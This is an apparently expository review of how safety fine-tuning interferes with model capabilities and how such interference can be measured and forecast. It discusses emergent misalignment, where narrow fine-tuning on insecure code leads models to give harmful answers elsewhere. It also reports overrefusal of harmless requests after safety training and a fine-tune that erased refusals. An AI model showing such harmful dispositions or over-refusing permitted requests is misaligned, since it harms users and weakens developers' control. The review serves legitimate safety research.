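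Training raised the model's honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. For example, the original model wrote an article claiming that *T. rex* never existed, while the trained one objected to the premise. The researchers considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original's average performance on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and chose the one with the highest MASK score. Choosing by that score tends to overstate the gain in honesty. The experiment shows that honesty can improve a good deal with limited loss of other skills, but it doesn't show that there is no loss.

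Admitting ignorance is another form of honesty. In the experiments on abstention and calibration described earlier, accuracy usually fell by a few points or less, and some training methods avoided the loss. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that earlier methods for teaching models to admit ignorance inevitably cause forgetting and worsen performance on the tasks the models were trained for. It's unclear whether a rank-1 update would be enough for honesty, which requires the model to compare what it writes with what it believes.

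### Young's theory of the alignment tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) formalizes the idea that representations have limited room. It treats safety as a direction *v* in activation space and each capability as another direction *c*. Fine-tuning shifts the activations by δ, whose length can't exceed a budget. The safety gain is *v* · δ, and the change in a capability is *c* · δ.

All the capability directions together span a subspace. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto it:

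$$\tau = \|P_C\, v\|^2$$

The tax rate τ is 0 if safety is orthogonal to every capability and 1 if it lies entirely inside the subspace. Training that leaves capabilities unchanged can use only the part of *v* outside the subspace, which has length √(1 − τ). With a single capability, τ is the square of its overlap with safety, *v* · *c*. If the overlap is 0.3, the tax rate is 0.09, and about 95% of the largest possible safety gain is available without changing the capability. If the overlap is 0.9, the tax rate is 0.81, and about 44% of the gain is available.

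Squaring the overlap removes its sign, so the squared value doesn't show whether the overlap helps or harms. The last column below shows the result if training uses its entire budget of 1 on safety.

| Overlap | Tax rate | Safety gain available with capability held fixed | Change in capability from maximizing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 95% | +0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 95% | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% | +0.9 |
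| −0.9 | 0.81 | 44% | −0.9 |

When the overlap is positive, safety training improves the capability, so "tax" is the wrong word. Young says that at a tax rate of 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but this follows from the paper's equations only when the overlap is negative. At an overlap of +1, safety and capability rise together. Young discusses such cases as "negative tax", but a developer who measured only the tax rate couldn't tell whether the overlap was positive or negative.

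Many small overlaps can add up. If safety has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated capabilities, the tax rate is 0.0025 for each capability but 0.25 for all of them combined. Holding all 100 fixed would leave 87% of the safety gain. If the capabilities overlap with one another, the combined rate can be lower than the sum.

Young also argues that holding reasoning fixed improves the trade-off between two unrelated safety goals that pull reasoning in opposite directions, but the improvement comes only from how the paper measures gains. It measures each gain as a share of what is still possible under the constraint, so with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5, the largest equal gain rises from 71% to 82%. In absolute terms, that gain is 0.71 of the budget with or without the constraint. A constraint can guide a poor training method away from bad updates, but it can't add better updates to those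 already available.

### The part that shrinks and the part that doesn't

Young divides the tax rate into two parts. Some capabilities overlap with safety because of their content. Writing persuasively and manipulating people both require a model of what the reader believes, for example, and no amount of extra room will separate them. Other overlaps are accidents of packing many directions into a limited space, and these shrink as the space gets wider. If the accidental directions are random, the average rate in a model of width *d* is roughly

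$$\tau(d) \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d}$$

Here τ<sub>0</sub> is the irreducible part and *m* is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. If τ<sub>0</sub> is 0.09 and *m* is 400, then at a width of 4,096 the rate is about 0.19, and 90% of the safety gain is possible without losing capability. At 16,384, the rate is about 0.11 and the share is 94%. The share can't exceed 95% at any width.

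This assumes that *m* stays the same. If larger models acquire unrelated capabilities in proportion to their width, *m*/*d* doesn't fall, and increasing model size doesn't reduce the competition.

Young proposes measuring the tax rate for each capability in models of several widths. A rate that keeps falling as width increases would indicate accidental overlap, while one that levels off would indicate a conflict in content. The paper contains no experiments. Young lists earlier findings that fit the theory, including those on LoRA and NSPO, but doesn't count them as evidence because other theories would fit them too. The theory describes only small changes and assumes that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction.

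### Do larger models lose less?

Early results suggested that safety dispositions compete with skills for capacity. According to Canale's survey of earlier findings, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

Some of the newer experiments described earlier show the same pattern. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on SafeChain responses, the average drop in reasoning performance shrank as model size increased and disappeared at 8 billion parameters. But the larger models may have lost less because the responses were more like their own outputs, rather than because they had more capacity.

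One gentler training method caused little loss in reasoning. *EOPSA* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on their own responses, correcting only about 9 to 12 tokens in each. Average safety rose from 79.6% to 99.2% on the smaller model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the larger. Average reasoning scores changed by 0.54 and 0.34 points, well within the noise. The training still had a side effect on the smaller model, which refused 6.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

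Canale ran a broader test on seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring how much computing it took to bring each model to a fixed level of safety while its MMLU score stayed within two points. Correcting false answers took about the same computing at every size. Correcting risky stated dispositions took about three times as much computing on a model ten times as large. Because each training example takes roughly ten times as much computing on a model ten times as large, the larger models needed fewer examples in both cases. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify.

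All this training used low-rank updates, so small updates can correct more than refusal. But the models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than staying truthful in conversation. Compute also grew more steeply among the largest models. Canale measured the effort needed to correct models, which could fall as they get larger even if the capability they lose does not.

None of these experiments measured the overlap between safety and capability directions at several widths. Their results are consistent with Young's prediction, but also with simpler explanations, such as larger models needing less change to learn the same behaviour.

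## How can interference be measured reliably?

Several disputes in earlier sections depended on a missing control, a test with only 30 problems, or a score that didn't separate ability from style. A careful experiment can avoid all three flaws, but it needs more training runs than most studies have done.

### A sound experiment

Every run should start from the same checkpoint and have the same length. Researchers can divide the training data into two equal parts, one for each trait, and fill each part with either examples of its trait or neutral examples. Neutral examples have the same format, length and author as the others but don't encourage either trait. For DirectRefusal, these could be harmless questions with equally short answers. Shuffling the two parts together prevents forgetting caused by the order of training.

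The table shows invented results for safety and mathematics, in percent. Each run is repeated with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and other chance details of training.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused (mean) | Mathematics solved (three seeds) | Mathematics solved (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60 | | 70 |
| Neutral + neutral | 60 | 66, 67, 68 | 67 |
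| Safety + neutral | 90 | 61, 63, 65 | 63 |
| Neutral + mathematics | 52 | 77, 78, 79 | 78 |
| Safety + mathematics | 88 | 75, 75, 78 | 76 |

Safety training's interference with mathematics is −4 points (63 − 67). Comparing with the starting model would give −7, but fine-tuning of any kind accounts for three of those points. Mathematics training lowers refusals by eight points (52 − 60).

The joint run shows whether the loss persists when the model trains for both traits. In this run, safety data lower the mathematics score by only two points, from 78 to 76, and the model still refuses 88% of harmful requests. Most of the conflict therefore disappears when the training data cover both traits.

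The seeds show how far to trust these differences. The mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 2 points after safety training and 1 point after neutral training, so the standard error of the four-point loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3} + \frac{1^2}{3}} \approx 1.3$$

The loss is about three times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that it is real, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard error. The two-point loss in the joint run is 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

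Each method also needs to be tested at several training strengths, such as different learning rates or numbers of steps. Suppose that one method refuses 90% of harmful requests and solves 63% of the problems, while another refuses 70% and solves 66%. If an earlier checkpoint of the first method refused 70% and solved 68%, the first method is better at that level of safety, even though its final checkpoint solves fewer problems than the second method. Comparing whole frontiers of safety and capability avoids favoring a method just because it changes the model less.

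### CapTrack

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested an unusually wide range of traits. They built their test suite from 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the traits into three groups:

- **CAN** covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- **WILL** covers what it does by default, such as refusing, giving full answers and using bullet points.
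- **HOW** covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, software tools, citations and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

The study used seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Each was trained on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The table shows some of the changes after SFT on the legal mixture, as percentages of the original model's score.

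| Trait | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (HOW) | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Share of key points covered (WILL) | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Verbosity (WILL) | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting (WILL) | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

Default behaviour changed most. Among the capabilities, multilingual performance fell most, by up to 29.4% in the Llama models, while knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks could miss these changes. For example, after legal training, the largest Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

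Some declines are harmless. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may prefer shorter answers. Another large drop, 54.9% in Gemma, came from a test that cuts the question off the end of a long prompt and scores a refusal as a failure. A benchmark of abstention might score some of those refusals as successes.

DPO did much less damage than SFT. With the amount of data, mix of domains and learning rate matched, the average decline was about 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT. DPO did less damage even though it improved legal performance more, at least on the benchmark LegalBench, where its average relative gain in the main experiment was 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for SFT.

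Adding general data did not reliably help. Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3 and, in a separate test, removed the general half of the legal mixture. Each change helped some traits and hurt others. With Tülu data, models kept valid output formats better but refused fewer unsafe requests. Thede and colleagues conclude that specialised subject matter isn't the main cause of forgetting. This is probably because the general examples were also off-policy, so training on them could change a finished chat model's behaviour as much as training on legal examples did.

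CapTrack has no neutral run, so most of its figures give the total effect of training, like the −7 in the invented table. It used only one training seed and ran the tests three times on each model, but with settings that nearly always produce the same answer, so the repeats are little help in measuring random variation. Percentage changes also make strong models look more stable, because a five-point loss is a 6% decline from 90 but a 17% decline from 30.

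### Sampling error on 30 problems

Many claims about reasoning are based on scores on AIME, which has 30 problems. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 30 problems, that is 8.9 percentage points when *p* is 40% and 8.4 when *p* is 30%.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments on the safety tax, s1.1-32B's AIME score fell from 40% to 30% after training on SafeChain data and to 13.3% after DirectRefusal. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the first difference is

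$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.122$$

The ten-point fall is thus only 0.8 standard errors, well within chance. The fall to 13.3% is 2.4 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. A larger test can detect smaller losses. The SafeChain model's drop on MATH-500, from 91.6% to 87.4%, is less than half its drop on AIME but amounts to 2.2 standard errors.

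Few papers make such calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Repeated attempts and paired problems

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise because the test contains only a sample of possible questions. With *K* attempts at each of *N* questions, the standard error is

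$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prediction}}^2 / K}{N}}$$

Repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise, which can be large. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points when only the random seed changed. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

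Comparing models problem by problem reduces the data noise, because differences in difficulty cancel out if both models find the same problems hard. Suppose the differences between two models on 30 AIME problems have a data variance of 0.05 and a prediction variance of 0.35. The standard error is 11.5 points with one attempt per problem and 4.9 with 16, which makes a ten-point loss about two standard errors. More attempts can't reduce the standard error below 4.1 points, because there are still only 30 problems.

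Wang gives an example using HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, a score difference must reach about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level if the comparison is unpaired and uses one attempt per problem. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Neither technique measures the variation between training runs. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than chance would produce on one test, and less often on HellaSwag. Testing one checkpoint many times therefore can't replace a second training run.

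### Averages that hide opposite changes

A model can forget some answers and learn others while its score stays the same, as happened on individual problems in the joint training described earlier. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also subtract the changes expected from guessing. On questions with *k* options, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn into errors is

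$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1 - a_{\text{before}})(1 - a_{\text{after}})}{k - 1}$$

where *a* is accuracy. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions before and after training, but loses 12% of the answers and gains another 12%. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, leaving 9% forgotten and 9% learned.

The correction accounts only for blind guessing. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would get 21% of the questions right on a first attempt and wrong on a second, even without any training in between. That is more than the 12% in the example. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a setting that allows such variation, so their method may overstate forgetting. Testing the original model twice would show how much of the change is noise.

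Averaging over training runs can also hide damage. If one run loses six points in programming and another loses six in mathematics, the average loss is only three points in each subject. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the worst average loss, which is three points in this example, from the average of each run's worst loss, which is six. A developer who plans to release a single model needs the second measure. Testing many traits raises the risk of false alarms. If training changed nothing, about one in 20 independent tests would still show a significant difference at the 5% threshold.

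### Lost ability or changed behaviour

When a score falls, the easiest check is to read the answers and grade them more leniently. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard for a program to extract. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* also found that short output limits and missing chat formatting lowered scores.

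Changing a question's format can reverse a result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a three-point loss in common sense that appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models. When the researchers asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Running the original test on more models would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

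A hint in the prompt can reveal a skill that has stopped appearing by default. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), a model failed all 408 requests from an old task after learning a new one. When the prompt named the procedure to use but didn't give its steps, the model completed 69.85% of them. The original Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on the task, completed none with the same hint, so the hint alone didn't supply the skill.

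Such checks can show that an ability survived, but they can't show that it is gone, since another prompt might still bring it out.

### Does retraining restore or reteach?

Brief retraining is a stronger test, provided that it doesn't simply teach the ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, guarded against this with invented biographies:

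1. A small model learned facts about 100,000 fictional people and then how to answer questions about them.
2. It went on to train on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
3. The researchers retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even at the end of the new training, accuracy returned to about 96%.

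The retraining didn't include the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them but stopped using them to answer that kind of question.

Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment is less conclusive. Training the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples with instructions to be completely obedient lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99%. But refusal is easy to teach (see the section on safety and reasoning), so a model that had never learned it might have reached a similar score. A fair test would train such a model on the same ten refusals.

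Newer studies include this kind of control. In the chess experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire it as models that had learned and lost it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that a model relearned forgotten associations faster than it learned others it had seen equally often but never learned before.

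*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had been drilled on repeated solutions and then got worse at mathematics after instruction tuning. To test whether the skill was lost or suppressed, the researchers retrained the model on correct solutions to new problems. They also retrained a control model that hadn't been drilled, to check whether the retraining itself taught new mathematics. The control's score changed by at most 0.6 points, while the drilled model recovered enough to meet the preset threshold for calling its skill suppressed.

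The result also depends on when researchers run the test. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then removed some of its rules. At first the networks relearned most kinds of rule much faster than a network with random weights could learn them, but after long fine-tuning this advantage disappeared.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how both kinds of forgetting can occur in one run. Learning many similar new facts moves the model's representations of old facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. The model then fails to retrieve the old facts, although it still stores them. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up slowly and do lasting damage.

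When Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 1B facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without retraining on them, and then slowly declined. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update largely eliminated the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A test at the low point would therefore have greatly overstated the permanent loss, which is another reason to measure several checkpoints.

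### Judges and response length

Many dispositions can't be scored against an answer key, so researchers use a language model as a judge. CapTrack uses GPT-4o-mini for 14 of its 52 measures. It gives the judge narrow questions, such as whether the text supports one particular claim, and doesn't reveal which model wrote the answer. When Thede and colleagues tried other judges, the measured changes varied by a standard deviation of only 1.1 points on average.

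Judges that agree may still share a bias. A constant bias cancels out when the same judge scores a model before and after training. But if judges favour long answers and training makes answers shorter, the bias lowers the score after training, which looks like a loss of quality. Comparing a sample of the judges' scores with human ratings can reveal this.

Length can affect a score even when the judge is fair. In CapTrack, the models whose answers shrank most also covered the fewest of the expected points, as the table above shows. They may have forgotten the missing points or just stopped earlier. Asking the original and trained models for answers of the same length, then comparing their scores, would help to tell which.

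## Can interference be predicted before deployment?

The experiments in the last section measure interference after training has caused it. A forecast could give the developer an earlier warning, but how much damage it can prevent depends on when it is made.

| Forecast made from | Cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The data and the starting model | Processing a sample of the data, often with results from earlier runs | The whole run, so the worse model never exists |
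| A short trial run | Minutes of training, plus results from many earlier runs | Most of the cost of a bad run |
| Finished models | All the training | A bad merge or release |

Some quantities from earlier sections might also be useful for predicting interference. However, the covariance law covers only one small step, the alignment tax rate is untested, and the same KL divergence can occur with different amounts of forgetting.

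### Distance between tasks

One way to predict interference with little compute is to assume that new training does the most damage to the skills least like it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Taming the Implicit* (2026) on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that handles images and text. They used GRPO to teach it eight tasks in sequence, starting with remote sensing and ending with operating a graphical interface.

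To measure the distance between tasks, they ran 500 examples of each task through a frozen copy of the model, averaged each task's activations, and compared the averages by cosine distance. At every stage after the first, they recorded how much the score fell on the earlier task farthest from the new one.

Over these seven stages, distance and forgetting had a correlation of 0.784. Most of that came from one stage, in which the model learned mathematics and forgot remote sensing, the most distant task, more than any other. Without that stage, the correlation was 0.179, which is indistinguishable from zero with six data points. Distance also didn't explain the average forgetting at each stage. The measure needs no training, so it may be worth using to spot extreme cases, but it can't yet rank ordinary ones.

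### A hundred steps of training

A trial run shows how a particular model reacts to particular data. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) train for 100 steps and record ten measures, such as how steadily the error falls and how large the gradients are. They add 14 measures of the dataset, including its size and its share of near-duplicates. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs uses these 24 numbers to predict the fully trained model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

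Luo and colleagues carried out more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept 370 for testing. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

| Forecast based on | Typical error | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trial's error curve | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset measures only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial measures only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
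| All 24 measures | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The trial took about eight minutes on average, while a full run took about three hours of GPU time. A developer who wanted only runs scoring at least 55% and relied on the forecasts would fully train 36% of the candidates, save 58% of the computing and keep 94.5% of the successful runs. The forecasts were less useful when success was rare. Only 2.9% of runs reached 70%, and about seven in ten of the runs selected by forecast at that threshold would have fallen short.

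These results probably overstate how well the method would predict interference. The reported fit implies that the final scores had a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so many runs must have badly damaged the model, and severe damage is easier to predict than a three-point loss. Interference is also the difference between a planned run and its control. If a developer forecast both and the errors were independent, the typical error in the difference would be 1.47 × √2, or about 2.1 points.

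The method also needs new data for each base model. Predictors fitted to 400 runs on Llama-3-8B and 450 on Qwen2-0.5B had typical errors of 5.02 and 3.75 points, respectively. But the same 24 measures also predicted the original models' TruthfulQA scores, with a typical error of 2.17 points, so one trial could forecast several traits if someone had tested the earlier runs for each of them. Luo and colleagues didn't try this with refusals, and they warn against using the tool as a safety filter.

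### Warnings during training

A developer can also try to predict the damage from each update during training. The inner product of a small update with the gradient of the old task's error approximates the change in that error, as in the projection methods described earlier.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) uses the full update that the optimiser applies, which combines the current gradient with momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. This matters because the two can pull in opposite directions. In all 13 replayed runs, momentum on balance moved probability away from the old answers, while the current gradient moved it back.

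Ruscio and colleagues tested a predictor of interference on eight small models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. Each model learned which of two colours went with each of 32 objects, and then learned a second set of pairings. The predictor forecast whether an update would raise the error on the first set by more than 0.05. They fitted it on OLMo-1B and applied it unchanged to the other seven models.

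They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For warnings one update ahead, a predictor that used only past errors scored 0.62 to 0.86 across the seven models. Adding the gradient calculation raised the range to 0.80 to 0.96.

In a second problem, a Pythia model learned to classify sentiment and then news topics. The rise in sentiment error after the previous update was a slightly better warning than the gradient calculation for that update. It scored 0.85, 0.85 and 0.94 in three runs, compared with 0.82, 0.85 and 0.93 for the gradient calculation, and measuring it requires no gradients.

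Good warnings didn't clearly prevent forgetting either. In two runs, Ruscio and colleagues used the gradient calculation to choose 16 updates at which to intervene, but the final error on the old task was within the range they got by intervening at random times.

Error may also rise without the model losing a skill. In all 18 runs on the classification tasks, the models became less likely to give any of the old answers, but in 16 they became better at choosing among them. A forecast of total error can't distinguish these two changes.

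### Forecasts from finished models

In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) predict the effects of merging two specialist models. Their main results concern image classifiers, not language models. They fine-tuned copies of one vision model on six tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite images, and added part of one copy's weight change to another.

If θ<sub>A</sub> is the specialist for task A and τ<sub>B</sub> is the weight change learned for task B, the forecast for the merged model's outputs *z* on task A is

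$$z_A(\theta_A + \alpha\tau_B) \approx z_A(\theta_A) + \alpha\, J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B$$

Here α is the fraction of the change to add, and *J*<sub>A</sub> describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The calculation uses 256 unlabelled examples and doesn't require building the merged model.

With α at 0.4, the predicted loss of accuracy correlated with the actual loss at 0.75 across 30 pairs of tasks. The similarity between the two weight changes, a common rough guide, correlated with it at only 0.12. The actual changes were small, averaging 0.6 points, and the predictions were off by 0.3 points on average.

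The forecast became much less accurate for complete merges of all six tasks. Its average error in predicting accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 11.8 points across five merging methods. Calculating the response at two points on the way to the merged model reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

The calculation also has to start from the specialist. When Hidekel and Raviv calculated the response at the original model, the predicted change in outputs was almost unrelated in direction to the actual change (a cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.95 at the specialist). Most of this difference arose within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning. For these classifiers, even a very short trial run would therefore provide information that isn't available from the original model.

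In small tests on language models, forecasts from the original model were somewhat better, with cosines from 0.11 to 0.68, but those from the specialists were still more accurate, at 0.77 to 0.98. The method could predict only changes in error on fixed text, not which of the models' own answers would get worse.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow subject can change a model's dispositions far outside that subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that appears on prompts outside the training subject, produces content outside that subject, and isn't just a loss of ability.

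This is a hard test of prediction because the data may show only a narrow flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also shows fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment but different patterns of bad behaviour, so even a correct forecast of the overall rate could miss the disposition a developer cares about.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, estimate from training data how a trait will shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes the method. For sycophancy, it works like this:

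1. Prompt the model to be sycophantic, then prompt it not to be, and record its activations each time.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, *v*, is the persona vector for sycophancy.
3. Compare the activations for the training answers with those for the model's own answers, and measure the difference along *v*.

With *h̄* for average activations, the predicted push towards the trait is

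$$\frac{(\bar h_{\text{data}} - \bar h_{\text{model}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own answers average 0.5, the data push the model towards sycophancy by 2.5. If its own answers already average 2.8, the push is only 0.2. Training on the model's own unselected answers would give a push of about zero.

The same measure can flag individual examples, including some that ordinary content filters miss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning, and that adding or subtracting them could cause or suppress misalignment. The directions also seem stable, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished model. This is encouraging for forecasts made from a starting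 model, but steering a model doesn't test whether the vectors predict how training will change it.

The method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also needs a vector for each trait, so it misses changes in traits that nobody thought to check.

### Can a reader of the data foresee the shift?

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested forecasts that don't require activations. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, hallucination and excessive refusal. For each combination, the forecaster estimated the probability that the failure would increase significantly, and by more than it drifts under harmless fine-tuning. The comparison with harmless fine-tuning serves as a control, like the neutral runs in the last section.

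Their best forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages this failure, as judged by language models that read a sample of it
- the highest such rating the dataset received for any failure, as a sign of broad harm
- how often the model already showed the failure before training

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to results from 12 weaker models, then tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets that weren't used in the fitting. Failures increased in 95 of the 426 test cases. A lower Brier score means more accurate probabilities.

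| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Fitted formula with the four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Language models given only the question, a description of the target model and 100 training examples did much worse. The AUROC of 17 leading models ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own changes scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

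The formula is useful but far from reliable. In the runs used to fit it, failures increased about 25% of the time. Forecasting 25% for every test case would have given a Brier score of about 0.174, and the formula's score was a little under a quarter lower. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that the constant forecast would have scored better.

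Most of the formula's accuracy came from the general frequency of each failure and the broad harm rating. The rating for the specific failure added little beyond these two, because datasets that caused one kind of failure usually caused several.

A model's failure rate before training was by itself a poor predictor of whether the model would get worse, with an AUROC of 0.41. For any one kind of failure, the models that got worse tended to start with slightly lower rates, largely because the test counts only the rise from the starting rate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found something similar in four models pretrained on different mixes of text about AI. Some were much less misaligned than others at first, but all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

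Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and they had planted flaws in most of their datasets. They also used the forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. This reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice test for all four models they tried. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

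### Which prompts are at risk

Zhang and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether one can predict which prompts a fine-tuned model will misbehave on. A simple predictor, fitted to the activations that each test prompt produced before fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so testers can't use it to stop the fine-tuning run, but it could help them choose what to check next.

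They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations of test and training prompts in more similar ways when those activations had overlapped beforehand. A new disposition may therefore spread most easily to prompts that resemble the training prompts, but the skill most forgotten in Liu and colleagues' experiment was the least similar one. A single measure of similarity is therefore unlikely to predict both how dispositions spread and which skills are forgotten.

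### Small models, short trials and single stages

A trial on a small model can miss problems that would appear in a larger one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, mainly in those above 200 billion parameters, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67). But smaller models aren't necessarily safe, since Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

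A short trial can also end before the damage appears. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly increased as the training error fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule didn't clearly improve the tradeoff. Curvature can also make damage speed up after a harmless start. These are all reasons to test several checkpoints during the full run.

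Results from one stage may not apply to the next. With GRPO, Liu and colleagues saw average losses of less than one point after each of the second to fifth tasks, but 5.8 points after the seventh. A forecast based on the early stages would have missed the larger loss.

The test by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that forecasts can carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, but it covers only SFT on 1,000 examples at a time. TuneAhead covers LoRA on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on warnings during training comes from even smaller models that gave one-word answers. None of these studies forecasts the combined effect of the SFT, preference training and RL that a commercial model receives.

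### A procedure for one safety run

Even weak forecasts can be useful if a developer records them and checks how well they did:

1. List the traits at risk. For each one, choose a test and the largest acceptable change.
2. Before training, write down the expected change and the probability that it will exceed the limit.
3. Run a short trial and a control of the same length on neutral data.
4. Update the forecasts. If one exceeds its limit, change the plan and repeat the trial.
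5. Train in full, testing several checkpoints and the finished model.
6. Score the final forecasts against a simple baseline, such as the average change in earlier runs.

Suppose a lab plans 1,000 steps of SFT to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The numbers below are invented, and each change is in percentage points relative to the control.

| Trait | Limit | First forecast | After first trial | After second trial | Average of earlier runs | Result |
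|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | −4 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Harmless requests refused | +8 | +4 | +12 | +6 | +11 | +7 |
| Instructions followed | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
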